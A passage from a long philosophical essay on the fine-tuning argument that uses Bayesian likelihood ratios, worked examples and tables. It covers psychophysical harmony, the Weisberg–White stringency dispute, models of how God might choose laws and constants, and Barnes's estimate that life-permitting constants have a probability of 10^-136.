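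They illustrate this with an island of boulders that seem too heavy for anyone to move. A visitor who finds them in a neat circle should conclude that people have been there and could move them after all. In the same way, someone fairly confident of functionalism should let the match change their mind. Suppose the match has a probability of 1/1000 on naturalism, 1/1000 on theism if functionalism is true, and 1/10 on theism if God can choose the laws. For someone who is 90 percent sure of functionalism even supposing that God exists, the probability of the match on theism is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001, or 0.0109. The match still favours theism by a factor of about 11, compared with 100 if they were certain that God could choose the laws.

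The reply does assume, as Cutter and Crummett acknowledge, that we could not know just by thinking carefully that pain goes with avoidance. Type-A physicalists disagree. They hold that a state which made people eagerly seek more of it would not be pain, just as a bachelor can't have a wife. On that view the match is certain in advance. *A Comprehensive Critique of the Argument from Psychophysical Harmony* (2023), a blog post, lists this among several serious views that avoid the puzzle, along with eliminative materialism, which denies that there are such experiences, and error theory, which denies that anything is really good or bad. Cutter and Crummett reject error theory because they think it is as obvious as anything in philosophy that terrible pain is bad.

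Even someone who finds all these views implausible may have to limit the force of the argument. If their credence in type-A physicalism is 0.2 on the assumption of naturalism, the match has a likelihood of at least 0.2 on naturalism. Its likelihood on theism can't be more than 1, so the match can favour theism by at most a factor of 5. For a factor of 50, they would have to be at least 98 percent sure, supposing naturalism, that views of this kind are false, and it is hard to be that sure of anything about consciousness.

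### How much detail to include

The match between pain and avoidance is a different fact from R. Restrictive laws could have given brains the wrong feelings, and permissive laws could have given electrons the right ones, as in Sinhababu's story where attraction feels like longing. So even if Cutter and Crummett are right, P(R|T) may still be lower than P(R|N). Invented numbers show how this could happen:

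| Description of the laws | Likelihood on theism | Likelihood on naturalism | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some matter has a mind | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Only complex structures have minds (R) | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| R, and pain goes with avoidance | 0.015 | 0.001 | 15 |
| Exactly our laws | 0.000000015 | 0.000000001 | 15 |

Each row adds detail to the one above it, so the likelihoods can only fall, but the ratio can move either way. It falls at R because in this example God usually prefers permissive laws. It rises in the next row because God usually wants feelings to fit behaviour. It stays the same in the last row because there are a million equally probable ways to fill in the remaining details and God has no preference among them. Further detail could lower the ratio again. For example, pain often continues when there is nothing left to avoid, as in the last weeks of a fatal illness, which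 we would not expect from a good God who chose the laws to make pain useful.

People can disagree about whether "the psychophysical laws" are equally probable on both hypotheses just because they have different descriptions of the laws in mind. A defender of the fine-tuning argument who holds our actual laws fixed has put the last row into the background, and its ratio is 15. One who holds only R fixed has used the second row, which has a ratio of 0.3. Either is allowed if the odds include the corresponding ratio. Someone who starts with R and later adds the match between pain and avoidance should multiply 0.3 by the ratio of the match given R, which is 50 here. The result is again 15.

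### The cost of being wrong

The equality premise could be false without changing the conclusion much. In the main example, the constants favour theism by a factor of 1000 once R is in the background. If R is a tenth as probable on theism as on naturalism, instead of equally probable, the combined factor is 100. Prior odds of 1 to 9 then become 100 to 9, and the credence in theism is about 92 percent instead of 99. If R is ten times as probable on theism, the combined factor is 10,000 and the credence is 99.9 percent. But if the constants favoured theism only by a factor of 5, and R were a tenth as probable on theism, the combined factor would be 1/2 and the two facts together would be evidence for naturalism.

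Errors in theism's favour are limited because the ratio can't exceed 1/P(R|N). A physicalist naturalist who puts P(R|N) at 0.91 can't get a ratio above about 1.1, however valuable brains may be to God, so Swinburne's argument can do little more than restore equality in that case. A dualist who thinks restrictive laws have a probability of only 0.01 on naturalism could get a ratio as high as 100.

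The ratio can be very small only if P(R|T) is very small, and uncertainty about God's preferences keeps P(R|T) from being very small. Suppose P(R|N) is 1/2, and someone gives equal credence to a God who is indifferent, so that P(R|T) is also 1/2, and a God who would choose restrictive laws only once in 2000 times. P(R|T) is then the average of the two probabilities, about 1/4, and the ratio for R is about 1/2. If the person were certain of the second view, the ratio would be 1/1000.

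## How a designer would choose the laws and the constants

Even if God doesn't care whether the psychophysical laws are restrictive or permissive, the equality premise doesn't automatically follow, because the probabilities depend on how God chooses. If God chooses directly between the two kinds of law, it seems natural to give each a probability of 1/2. But if God picks with no favourites from all the possible universes that contain minds, and nearly all of those have permissive laws, God will nearly always end up with permissive laws without having preferred them. R therefore has very different probabilities in the two cases.

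Philosophers have already had this argument about a different fact, the stringency of the physical laws (S).

### The dispute over stringency

Jonathan Weisberg began this debate in 2010 by taking the existence of life as already known and asking what the discovery of stringent laws adds. He argued that a designer who wants life could get it under stringent or lax laws, so "a fine-tuned cosmology seems no more likely given a designer than given not" (quoted by Ballivian). If Weisberg is right, the stringency of the laws adds nothing to the case for a designer once we know that there is life.

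To test this, suppose there are two kinds of physical law, each with a hundred possible settings of the constants. Stringent laws permit life at one setting and lax laws at ninety-nine, so 100 of the 200 possible universes contain life. If there is no designer, we should consider all 200 equally probable. But once we learn that there is life, we should be 99 percent sure that the laws are lax, since chance is far more likely to produce life under lax laws. So the even split Ballivian suggests between "barely" and "widely" life-permitting universes can't be right if the universe arose by chance, whether or not it is right if God designed it.

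White (2011), in *What fine-tuning's got to do with it*, argues that the assumptions Weisberg grants are enough to make S relevant. His crucial premise, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, is that stringent laws are not evidence against a designer when we set aside the fact that there is life. In the example, a designer therefore chooses stringent laws with a probability of at least 1/2. Learning that there is life doesn't lower that probability, since the designer will ensure life whichever laws it chooses. Without a designer, learning that there is life lowers the probability of stringent laws to 1/100. Given life, then, S favours a designer by a factor of at least 50.

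Weisberg replied in 2012 by denying the premise. Defenders of design think that life is more probable with a designer than without one, and less probable under stringent laws than under lax ones. If we also assume that a designer is equally likely to choose any of the 100 universes with life, stringent laws have a probability of only 1/100 if there is a designer, compared with 1/2 if there isn't, so stringency alone is evidence against design.

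The table gives the factors by which each fact favours a designer, taking 1/2 as the value for the second designer.

| The designer is equally likely to choose | Stringency alone | Life, given stringency | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| any universe with life | 1/50 | 100 | 2 |
| either kind of law | 1 | 100 | 100 |

Even if we know nothing about stringency, life is twice as probable with a designer, because half of the 200 universes contain life. On Weisberg's assumption, the total factor is still 2 after we learn S, so S adds nothing. Bradley replies in *Weisberg on design* that a narrow range makes life stronger evidence, but that concerns the middle column, where the two sides agree.

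Weisberg anticipated the defense that a designer might choose the laws first, without yet thinking about life, and only then choose constants to suit them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that we have little experience with cosmic designers and can't easily predict what they would do. That is fair, but it counts just as much against the assumption that a designer is equally likely to choose any universe with life.

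### Dividing credence between two models

Dorst and Dorst, in *Splitting the (In)Difference*, think that nobody should be sure which side is right, and that this uncertainty is enough to make S evidence for a designer. They start from two premises that both sides accept: a designer, as they use the term, is certain to create life, and if there is life but no designer, every possible world with life is equally likely.

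They then state the disagreement as a choice between two further premises about what a perfectly rational person would expect from a designer. According to Life-Indifference, every world with life is equally likely. According to Stringency-Indifference, every degree of stringency is equally likely. For the second, they offer the analogy of a novelist who intends to write a story in which, among many other things, a hero overcomes a challenge. We shouldn't expect the challenge to be easy. The novelist can get the hero past any obstacle, so its difficulty will depend on the novelist's other aims, which we don't know.

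The two premises gave probabilities for laws as stringent as ours that differ by more than fifty orders of magnitude, and a square shows where the number comes from. Each point in the square is a possible world. From left to right the laws become laxer, from laws that permit life at no setting of the constants to laws that permit it at every setting. The vertical direction represents the settings. The worlds with life then fill a triangle that takes up half of the square. Now draw a thin vertical strip of width *w* far over on the left, where only 1 setting in 10<sup>53</sup> permits life. (Dorst and Dorst take this figure from Robin Collins and call it extremely generous to the possibility of life.)

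- On Stringency-Indifference, the probability that the laws fall in the strip is its share of the width, which is *w*.
- On Life-Indifference, it is the strip's share of the triangle's area. That is *w*/10<sup>53</sup> divided by 1/2, or 2*w*/10<sup>53</sup>.

The first probability is 5 × 10<sup>52</sup> times the second, which is also the probability of such laws if there is life and no designer. So a credence in Stringency-Indifference of just over 2 in 10<sup>53</sup> makes S evidence for a designer, even if laws like ours have zero probability on every other view of the designer. To avoid this conclusion, someone would have to consider Stringency-Indifference less likely than getting 175 heads in a row from a fair coin.

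A credence that barely passes the threshold makes S only extremely weak evidence for a designer. The argument's strength comes mostly from how fast the factor grows above the threshold. With a credence of one in a million in Stringency-Indifference, S favours a designer by a factor of at least 5 × 10<sup>46</sup>. The result also holds if the indifference is only approximate, or if we draw the boundary of the triangle somewhat differently, since small errors don't matter to a gap of that size. Weisberg's conclusion is more fragile because it requires the probabilities with and without a designer to match exactly. They would differ if a designer were even slightly more likely than chance to choose stringent laws.

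Dorst and Dorst use the same set-up to answer a familiar complaint, that defenders of design would also have claimed lax laws as evidence, by saying that somebody must have made the world so hospitable. The complaint sounds plausible only if we lose track of whether we have already counted life. In the example with 200 universes, suppose we divide our credence evenly between the two models. A designer then chooses stringent laws with a probability of 0.255, the average of 1/100 and 1/2. If we ignore life, lax laws are evidence for a designer, because their probability is 0.745 with one and 0.5 without. But given life, their probability without a designer rises to 0.99, so lax laws count against design, and stringent laws favour it by a factor of about 25.

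They think the credence Stringency-Indifference deserves depends on some old disputes in metaphysics. One is whether the designer keeps intervening after creation. A designer who does can produce life under any laws, so stringency is no obstacle, but one who doesn't has to choose a universe that will produce life unaided. Another is whether past, present and future are all equally real. If they are, it is hard to separate creating a universe from adjusting it later, which favours Life-Indifference. The last is whether the laws of nature govern what happens or only summarise it. If they govern, it seems a designer would settle them first, but if they only summarise, a designer has no special reason to think about them separately.

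The point about intervention also somewhat weakens the constants as evidence, which they don't mention. The picture of God that most favours Stringency-Indifference is of one who readily adjusts the course of nature, and such a God has less need of life-permitting constants.

### From physical laws to the laws about minds

The two models don't require the laws to be physical, so we can also apply them to the psychophysical laws. This extends the dispute beyond what Weisberg, White, and Dorst and Dorst were arguing about. We again chose the numbers to make the arithmetic easy.

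As in the main example, R has a probability of 1/2 on naturalism, and life-permitting constants have a probability of 1/1000 given R. If the constants have a thousand possible settings under each kind of psychophysical law, there are 2,000 possible universes, all equally likely if naturalism is true. All thousand settings produce minds under permissive laws, since even hydrogen gas can think, but only one does under restrictive laws. So 1,001 of the universes contain minds, and one of those has both restrictive laws and life-permitting constants.

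In the laws-first model, God first picks the kind of law, with a probability of 1/2 for each, and then picks constants that allow minds under that kind of law. In the whole-universe model, God is equally likely to pick any of the 1,001 universes with minds.

| How God chooses | Probability of R on theism | Ratio for R | Ratio for C, given R | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws first | 1/2 | 1 | 1000 | 1000 |
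| Whole universes | 1/1001 | about 1/500 | 1000 | about 2 |

The laws-first model matches the marksman at Leslie's wall who picks a square and shoots the nearest fly, and the whole-universe model matches the last marksman, who picks any fly at random. If the odds of theism start at 1 to 9, the laws-first model raises the credence in theism to 99 percent, and the whole-universe model raises it to 18 percent. God has no preference between the two kinds of law on either model, but the equality premise is true on the first and badly wrong on the second.

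This helps answer a type of objection that Metcalf (2022) addresses in *Against Indifference Objections to the Fine-Tuning Argument*. Critics say that God should be indifferent between certain features of our universe and their contraries, and that these features are therefore surprising on theism. Metcalf argues that such objections fail, and also tries to show that the features are more surprising given atheism. For restrictive laws, at least, God's indifference isn't enough to make the objection work, because on the laws-first model R is exactly as surprising given an indifferent God as it is given naturalism.

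Now suppose that someone finds the whole-universe model much more plausible and, on the assumption that God exists, gives the laws-first model a credence of only 1 percent. The probability of R and C together on theism is then

0.01 × 1/2 + 0.99 × 1/1001, or about 0.006.

On naturalism, the probability of the two facts together is 1/2000. They therefore favour theism by a factor of about 12, which turns prior odds of 1 to 9 into 12 to 9, a credence of about 57 percent. A person who is 99 percent sure that God chooses in the way that nearly destroys the argument should still conclude that God probably exists.

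A 1 percent credence in the laws-first model isn't negligible here. If that credence drops to 0.1 percent, the factor is only about 3. The threshold in the dispute about stringency was so low because the fraction of life-permitting settings was so small, and the same holds for the laws about minds. If the fraction were Barnes's one part in 10<sup>136</sup> instead of 1/1000, a 1 percent credence would give a factor of about 10<sup>134</sup>.

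If the two models describe ways in which God might really choose, the evidence also bears on which of them is right. Of the 0.006 above, 0.005 comes from the laws-first model. So someone whose credence in that model, supposing that God exists, was 1 percent should raise it to about 83 percent. This increase is legitimate because the calculation already discounts the model's good fit by its very low prior.

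Both totals rest on the assumption that God is certain to create minds. If the probability that God would create them is only one half, every probability on theism is halved, and the totals fall to 500 and 1. On the whole-universe model, R and C together would then be no evidence for or against theism.

In Halvorson's *A Theological Critique of the Fine-Tuning Argument* (2018), God also chooses the laws, but the conclusion is very different. Halvorson argues that if most universes with our laws are lifeless, then whoever chose those laws chose in favour of lifeless universes, and our universe's having life is no new evidence for God. This conclusion would follow if God chose the laws and left the constants to chance, since life-permitting constants would then have a probability of 1/1000 on theism too. It doesn't follow if God chooses the constants as well, just as someone who buys a lock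 with a million possible combinations can still open it if they set the combination themselves.

### Why the whole-universe model cancels the evidence

The total of about 2 doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Let *r* be P(R|N), the probability of restrictive laws given naturalism, and let *ε* be P(C|N,R), the probability of life-permitting constants given naturalism and restrictive laws. Assume that minds exist wherever the laws and constants allow them, and that permissive laws always allow them.

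1. On naturalism, there are two ways to get minds. The laws may be restrictive and the constants right for complex bodies, which has a probability of *r* × *ε*. Or the laws may be permissive, which has a probability of 1 − *r*. The probability of minds is the sum, *r* × *ε* + 1 − *r*.
2. A God who is sure to create minds, and who otherwise chooses in the same proportions as chance, picks the combination of R and C with a probability of *r* × *ε* divided by that sum.
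3. On naturalism, the probability of the same combination is *r* × *ε*.
4. Dividing the second result by the third leaves the total likelihood ratio:

1 / (*r* × *ε* + 1 − *r*)

The strength of the evidence from the constants hardly affects the total, because the total's two factors offset each other. The ratio for C given R is 1/*ε*, which is enormous when *ε* is tiny. But the ratio for R is *ε* divided by the sum in the first step, so it is tiny too, and *ε* cancels when we multiply the two ratios. If physicists found that *ε* was 10<sup>−136</sup> and not 1/1000, the ratio for C given R would grow by a factor of 10<sup>133</sup>, the ratio for R would shrink by almost exactly the same factor, and the total would rise only from 1.998 to 2.

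Only the likelihood ratio of the bare fact that minds exist remains. On this model, God's existence changes the probability of every universe with minds by the same factor, so once we know that minds exist, learning which sort of universe they live in gives us no further evidence about whether God exists. This is Weisberg's conclusion about stringency, applied to minds.

The exception is when *r* is very close to 1. With *ε* at 1/1000, the formula gives these values:

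| Probability of R on naturalism (*r*) | Probability of R on theism | Total ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.009 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 91 |
| 0.999 | 0.5 | 500 |
| 1 | 1 | 1000 |

If permissive laws are nearly impossible, hardly any of the universes with minds have them, and God has to use constants that allow brains. But permissive laws must be extremely close to impossible for this to hold. At *r* = 0.99, the total can't exceed 100 however finely tuned the constants are, because 1 percent of universes are still permissive and God can choose from those.

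The formula also includes permissive laws among God's options, though as a rare one, so it leaves out any doubt about whether electrons could think at all. If theists assign a credence of 0.1 to the possibility that electrons could not think, and apply the whole-universe model to the remaining 0.9, the probability of R and C together on theism is at least 0.1. With the probability on naturalism at 1/2000, the total is about 200 instead of 2.

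### The room with the broken lock

The hotel analogy in bothsidesbrigade's essay leads to a more extreme result, that R and C together are equally improbable on theism and naturalism. If the hotel has a thousand rooms and only one has a broken lock, the guest has a 1/1000 chance of ending up in that room, whether the manager picks a room at random or the guest tries a single door.

Getting the same equality for our universe requires two assumptions. The first is that P(R|N) is close to 1, just as a guest without a manager can only get into the unlocked room. The probability of R and C together on naturalism is then about 1/1000. The second is the whole-universe model for theism, which corresponds to a manager with no reason to prefer any room. On that model the probability of R and C together is 1/1001, so the two facts favour neither hypothesis.

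This is consistent with the table above, where an *r* of 1 gave a total of 1000, because the formula spreads credence over the laws in the same way on both hypotheses and the essay doesn't. In the essay, the naturalist treats permissive laws as practically out of the question, while God chooses from a list in which they are at least as common as restrictive ones. The blogger's reason is that a naturalist can be a physicalist, while belief in a God without a body suggests that minds didn't have to depend on brains.

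So the two assumptions are compatible, but the equality disappears if we relax either. If the naturalist thinks permissive laws are as probable as restrictive ones, the total is 2. If P(R|N) stays at 1 but theists give a 1 percent credence to the laws-first model, the total is about 6. If they give a 10 percent credence to the view that simple matter couldn't possibly think, the total is about 100.

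The manager's lack of preference also need not make every room equally likely. Suppose the room with the broken lock is the only room in the east wing, and all the others are in the west wing. A manager with no reason to prefer any room could toss a coin to choose a wing, then give the guest any room in it. The guest would get the room with the broken lock half the time.

The whole-universe model also requires a count of the rooms, and the essay shows how hard that is to get. The blogger lists gallbladders, toenails, piles of rocks and clouds of helium among the things God might have joined to minds. Most of these wouldn't add to the list of universes with other constants, because laws that gave minds only to gallbladders, for example, would still require animals with gallbladders. But the blogger also says that God could have made minds without any physical reality, and nobody knows how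 many rooms to count for that. One extra room would make almost no difference. If there were a million, God would pick our kind of universe only about once in a million times, and the two facts together would count against theism by a factor of about 500, even with P(R|N) at 1/2.

### Which probabilities to assign first

The problem with counting is old. Huemer's *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* (2009) gives the example of Sue, who drives 100 miles in between one and two hours. If we spread our credence evenly over the possible times, the probability that the trip took less than an hour and a half is 1/2. But Sue's average speed was between 50 and 100 miles an hour, and if we spread our credence evenly over the possible speeds, the probability is 2/3.

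Another of Huemer's examples is closer to the dispute about God. A newly discovered process produces either A or B each time, and we know nothing else about it. If we treat every complete sequence of outcomes as equally likely, the probability that the next outcome is A is still 1/2 even after fifty As in a row, so we never learn from experience. If we instead treat every proportion of As as equally likely, the probability of another A after fifty in a row is 51/52. Spreading credence evenly over complete descriptions of what happens amounts to a strong opinion, in this case that the past is no guide to the future, even though it can seem like the most neutral choice. Huemer proposes to choose between such distributions by asking which facts are prior in the order of explanation.

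In *The structure of epistemic probabilities*, Climenhaga (2019) develops this idea into a general theory. On the standard mathematical approach, we first assign probabilities to complete descriptions of the situation, then work out all other probabilities from those. Climenhaga argues that we should instead start from the probability of each fact given the facts that directly explain it.

One of his arguments uses an urn with a black ball and a white ball. Somebody will draw twice. If the first ball is black, they set it aside, so the second must be white. If the first ball is white, they set it aside and add a green ball, so the second will be black or green. There are three possible sequences:

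| First draw, then second | Every sequence equally likely | In the order of explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Black, then white | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| White, then black | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| White, then green | 1/3 | 1/4 |

If we give each sequence the same probability, the first ball has a 2/3 chance of being white. That is absurd, since there is one ball of each colour and nobody has touched the green one yet. White comes out more probable only because two different outcomes could follow it. If we instead assign probabilities in the order of explanation, each colour gets 1/2 on the first draw, and we then divide white's half between its two outcomes.

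The whole-universe model has the same structure as the column of thirds. It makes permissive laws very probable on theism because so many settings of the constants can go with them, just as the extra green ball made white more probable. If God settles the psychophysical laws before the constants, then on Climenhaga's approach we assign probabilities to the laws first, and the number of suitable constants makes no difference to P(R|T).

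Defenders of the fine-tuning argument need to say more, however. Whoever draws the first ball doesn't choose it with the second in mind, but God can consider everything at once. If God compares complete universes and chooses one, that choice explains both the laws and the constants, and neither explains the other. Spreading credence over complete universes then also follows the order of explanation. So the theory doesn't settle which model to use, though it identifies what the models disagree about.

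The table of models left out the possibility that God might choose the constants first, without thinking about minds, and then choose psychophysical laws to suit them. Sinhababu's story suggests this order, since it begins with a universe of hydrogen and then turns to the laws that would let the hydrogen love. Such a God would get life-permitting constants only once in a thousand times, the same as chance. The other 999 times, the laws would have to be permissive to allow minds. Even when the constants did permit life, God would choose restrictive laws only half the time, because permissive laws would also allow minds. The probability of R and C together is therefore 1/2000, the same as on naturalism, so the two facts are no evidence for God.

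When we don't know the order of explanation, Climenhaga recommends averaging the probabilities from each possible order. Suppose we know the rules linking the two draws but not which draw comes first. If the draw that can only be black or white comes first, the probabilities are those in the right-hand column. If the draw with three possible colours comes first, each sequence has probability 1/3. If we consider the two orders equally likely, the first sequence in the table gets 5/12, the average of 1/2 and 1/3.

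We can do the same for God's choice. If we give each of the three models a third of our credence, supposing that God exists, the probability of R and C together on theism is about 1/6, and the total ratio is about 330. Nearly all of that comes from the laws-first model. Including the other two lowers the total by no more than the share of credence we give them.

The usual case for the equality premise spreads credence over the possible psychophysical laws in the same way on both hypotheses. Climenhaga also raises a problem for this approach. In a footnote, he criticises Swinburne for suggesting that Newton's law of gravity is probable in itself because it is simple. We might judge fundamental laws this way if we were certain that nothing deeper explains them. But Swinburne thinks that God explains them, so he should ask how probable the law is given what God might be trying to do. The same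 applies to R. A naturalist who thinks that the psychophysical laws have no explanation can spread credence over them directly, but a theist has to consider God's reasons first and may not arrive at the same number.

The choice between the models therefore depends on what we don't know about God. Weisberg's case requires only that God may well favour some universes over others and that we can't guess which. Suppose God scores each of the 1,001 universes with minds and creates the one with the highest score. If the scores are independent of each other, every universe is equally likely to win, and we get the whole-universe model. But if the scores depend mostly on the psychophysical laws, all the permissive universes score about the same. In that case, R has a probability of about 1/2, however many settings go with each kind of law, because we don't know which kind God would score higher.

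The second kind of scoring seems at least as plausible. The goods that theists and their critics argue about, such as friendship, mutual dependence and freedom from pointless suffering, depend far more on which things have minds and what those minds are like than on the exact strength of a force. A God who cared mainly about such goods would choose among laws first and then adjust the constants. A critic can answer that God values the physics for its own sake, perhaps for its beauty, and that a thousand settings under permissive laws offer more beauty to choose from than a single setting under restrictive ones. That is possible, but to bring the total below 12 in the main example, the critic would have to be more than 99 percent sure that God chooses this way.

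## How probable life-permitting constants are once the laws are held fixed

If the equality premise is true, the comparison depends on P(C|N,R) and P(C|T,R), the probabilities of life-permitting constants on naturalism and on theism, given the restrictive laws. The examples so far have mostly set P(C|N,R) to 1/1000 and P(C|T,R) to 1 to keep the arithmetic easy. Barnes estimates P(C|N,R) at one in 10<sup>136</sup>, and there is no accepted estimate of P(C|T,R).

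### How Barnes reaches one in 10<sup>136</sup>

For someone who knows only the equations of the standard theories, Barnes writes the probability of life-permitting constants on naturalism as

P(C|N,E) = ∫ P(C|α,E) × p(α|N,E) dα

where E stands for the equations and α for a setting of the constants. If each setting either permits life or doesn't, the integral is simply the share of credence that falls on the settings that do. R doesn't appear in the formula because it makes no difference to the constants on naturalism.

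This probability depends on how far the constants could have varied and how credence spreads over that range. For constants with physical units, such as the cosmological constant, Barnes uses the Planck scale as an upper limit and spreads credence evenly within it. A single particle as heavy as the Planck mass would become its own black hole, which current theories can't describe because they don't combine gravity with quantum mechanics. For constants that are pure numbers, he assumes that credence peaks at 1 and falls off on either side, because physicists usually expect these numbers to be roughly 1.

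| Constant | Where credence goes | Values that permit life | Probability, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmological constant | Evenly between minus and plus the Planck density | Within 10<sup>−90</sup> of the Planck density on either side of zero | 10<sup>−90</sup> |
| Strength of the Higgs field, which gives elementary particles mass (squared) | Evenly between zero and the Planck mass squared | From 6 × 10<sup>−35</sup> to 10<sup>−33</sup> of the maximum | 10<sup>−33</sup> |
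| Three numbers that set the masses of the up quark, down quark and electron | Mostly around 1 | Below about 3, 7 and 4 parts in 100,000 | 10<sup>−13</sup> |

Barnes treats the constants as independent and multiplies the three probabilities, which gives 10<sup>−136</sup>.

Several of Barnes's choices favour naturalism. He counts a cosmological constant as life-permitting if structures could go on forming for just one second, which allows values about 10<sup>30</sup> times the real one. He also leaves out constants whose physics is unsettled. The neutrino masses would have contributed another factor of 10<sup>−33</sup>, but massless neutrinos would also permit life, and he doesn't know how much credence to give that possibility.

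The assumption of an even distribution matters more than any of this. Barnes notes that other simple distributions give similar results unless they very heavily favour small values. To see how heavily, suppose the probability of a value below a fraction *f* of the maximum is *f*<sup>*k*</sup>. The distribution is even when *k* is 1, and smaller values of *k* put more credence near zero. For the cosmological constant, *f* is 10<sup>−90</sup>.

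| *k* | Probability of a life-permitting cosmological constant |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10<sup>−90</sup> |
| 1/2 | 10<sup>−45</sup> |
| 1/10 | 10<sup>−9</sup> |
| 1/100 | about 1/8 |

So the tuning can disappear, but only if we expect tiny values from the start. A possible reason to expect them is that someone with no idea of a quantity's scale could reasonably give every power of ten the same credence. Barnes rejects this distribution because zero is a possible value. Infinitely many powers of ten lie between zero and any positive value, so equal probabilities for them could not add up to 1.

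A better reason comes from how physicists think the cosmological constant gets its value. Hawthorne and Isaacs (2017), in *Misapprehensions about the Fine-Tuning Argument*, explain that it is the sum of many positive and negative contributions, each about 10<sup>120</sup> times larger than the total. They compare this to Bill and Melinda Gates spending billions in a year on islands and films, while gains in their Microsoft stock cancel the spending so exactly that they end the year less than a dollar richer. For the cancellation to be as exact as it is in the cosmological constant, this would have to happen about ten years in a row. We would find this astonishing even if we didn't think every possible change in their wealth was equally likely.

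Fowlie (2026), in *It's all in your head*, makes a similar point with a calculation about particle physics. He considers a theory in which a particle's mass is small only because an adjustable number nearly cancels a huge correction. He gives every power of ten the same credence for that number, the distribution that seemed to make small values unsurprising. The observed mass is still about 10<sup>32</sup> times less probable in this theory than in one without the correction.

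### Ranges that never end

No theory sets an upper limit on some of the pure numbers, including the strengths of the forces. Hawthorne and Isaacs discuss an objection that McGrew, McGrew and Vestrup (2001) and Colyvan, Garfield and Priest (2005) base on this. No probability distribution can be even over an infinite range. If every interval of equal length had the same probability, the total would be infinite if that probability were more than zero, and zero if it were zero, but the total has to be 1. McGrew and colleagues conclude that we can't meaningfully call one sort of universe more probable than another.

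Relaxing the rules of probability so that every finite interval can have a probability of zero doesn't help much. Hincks (2024) points out in *Does a Fine-Tuned Universe Tell Us Anything About God?* that any such interval is then overwhelmingly small, however wide. A constant that could vary by a factor of a trillion without harming life would look as finely tuned as one that could hardly vary at all.

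Hawthorne and Isaacs use an example to show how strange it would be to treat all possible values of the constants alike. One of two processes, each equally likely to be chosen, will produce a whole number. The first produces 1 with a probability of 1/2, 2 with a probability of 1/4, and so on. The second treats all whole numbers alike, so each has a probability of zero. Whatever number appears, it seems we should be certain that the first process produced it, although we could have known before looking that we would reach this conclusion. If we assigned credence to the constants under naturalism in the same way as the second process assigns probability to numbers, every possible measurement would count against naturalism, including measurements of lifeless universes.

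They reply that the fine-tuning argument doesn't need an even distribution. They reject the rule that equal ranges deserve equal credence, even for finite ranges, and point out that much of ordinary physics relies on uneven distributions. Barnes adds that physicists can't work out how probable any data are on a theory with adjustable constants unless they first assign credences to the constants. If the objection succeeded, nobody could test those theories in this way. As a fallback, he discards the pure numbers and keeps only the cosmological constant and the Higgs field, which still gives an estimate of 10<sup>−123</sup>.

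This answers the claim that there is no probability to find, but it doesn't make 10<sup>−136</sup> a measurement. Hincks doubts that the Planck scale is clearly the right cut-off, and says we can't calculate these odds as we can for a hand of poker. If the range for the cosmological constant stopped at 10<sup>−60</sup> of the Planck density, its factor would be 10<sup>−30</sup> and the total 10<sup>−76</sup>. That total is sixty orders of magnitude larger, but still far smaller than almost any probability we would assign to something God might do.

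### Credences and chances

The physicists Sabine Hossenfelder and James Wells object that there is one universe with one set of constants, and that it makes no sense to call those constants improbable without a random process behind them. Fowlie replies that the probabilities describe our uncertainty. A computer program that prints either 0 or 1 might be calculating the 10,000th binary digit of pi, or it might be using a source of random noise. If we don't know which, we should give each output a credence of 1/2, and we don't have to decide first whether the process is random.

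Fowlie is writing about rival theories in particle physics, but the reply works equally well for the fine-tuning argument. If P(C|N,R) expresses our uncertainty, however, it has to include our uncertainty about whether the constants are fundamental and whether ours is the only universe, a consequence less welcome to the argument's defenders. Barnes deliberately leaves both out of his calculation, since he treats the constants of the standard theories as if nothing explained them.

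### Why the probability may have a floor

Let M be the claim that something in nature makes life-permitting constants likely. It might be a deeper law that fixes them at suitable values, or a multiverse, a vast collection of universes in which the constants vary. Whatever else is true,

P(C|N,R) ≥ P(M|N,R) × P(C|N,R,M)

Suppose a naturalist gives M a credence of 0.01, and life-permitting constants have a probability of 0.5 if M is true. Then P(C|N,R) is at least 0.005, so the likelihood ratio can't be more than 200, even if life-permitting constants are certain on theism. This limit holds however narrow the life-permitting range is, even if it is only one part in 10<sup>136</sup> of the whole.

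Barnes replies that a deeper theory might make the universe either less or more finely tuned, and he thinks these possibilities cancel out. He gives the cosmological constant as an example of physics making the tuning worse, because astronomers found in 1998 that it isn't zero. He calls it the best case of fine-tuning we have.

But the possibilities don't cancel when we average the likelihoods. Suppose we give equal credence to three views of the underlying physics, which give life-permitting constants probabilities of 10<sup>−200</sup>, 10<sup>−136</sup> and 1/1000. The average is about 1/3000, and the first two views contribute practically nothing to it. Defenders of the fine-tuning argument rely on the same arithmetic when they say that even a slight chance that God wants living creatures is enough. Dorst and Dorst also rely on it, with their tiny credence in Stringency-Indifference. Defenders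 who use this arithmetic can't object when naturalists use it too.

The better reply is to question how much credence M deserves. A deeper law that fixes the constants doesn't necessarily fix them at life-permitting values. If all we know is that some law fixes them, we have to spread our credence over the values it might set, and the probability that they permit life is again 10<sup>−136</sup>. To raise that probability, we need a reason to expect a law that sets life-permitting values, and the reason can't be that those values permit life.

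Physicists sometimes have a reason to expect a life-permitting value. Barnes leaves the curvature of space out of his calculation because there are theoretical grounds for expecting it to be zero, which permits life. Hincks gives another example. The early universe had almost exactly the same density everywhere, although light had not had time to cross between its distant regions. And if the universe had been 1 percent denser one second after the Big Bang, it would have collapsed within seven minutes. If space expanded enormously in the first fraction of a second, as the theory of inflation holds, we should expect both of these apparently fine-tuned facts. Barnes suspects, however, that inflation itself needs fine-tuning.

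A law that fixed only one constant would leave most of the problem unsolved. Without the cosmological constant, Barnes's other factors still multiply to 10<sup>−46</sup>. A law that set the cosmological constant to exactly zero would permit life, but it would be false because the observed value isn't zero. We can count that law's contribution to P(C|N,R) only if we also ignore the observed value. Barnes also says that physicists have found no laws that permit life without some tuning of their constants or their form. For example, repulsive gravity would never gather matter into clumps, and without quantum mechanics electrically charged particles couldn't form stable atoms. These points give us some reason to keep our credence in a suitable deeper law small, though they don't show that it should be as low as 10<sup>−100</sup>.

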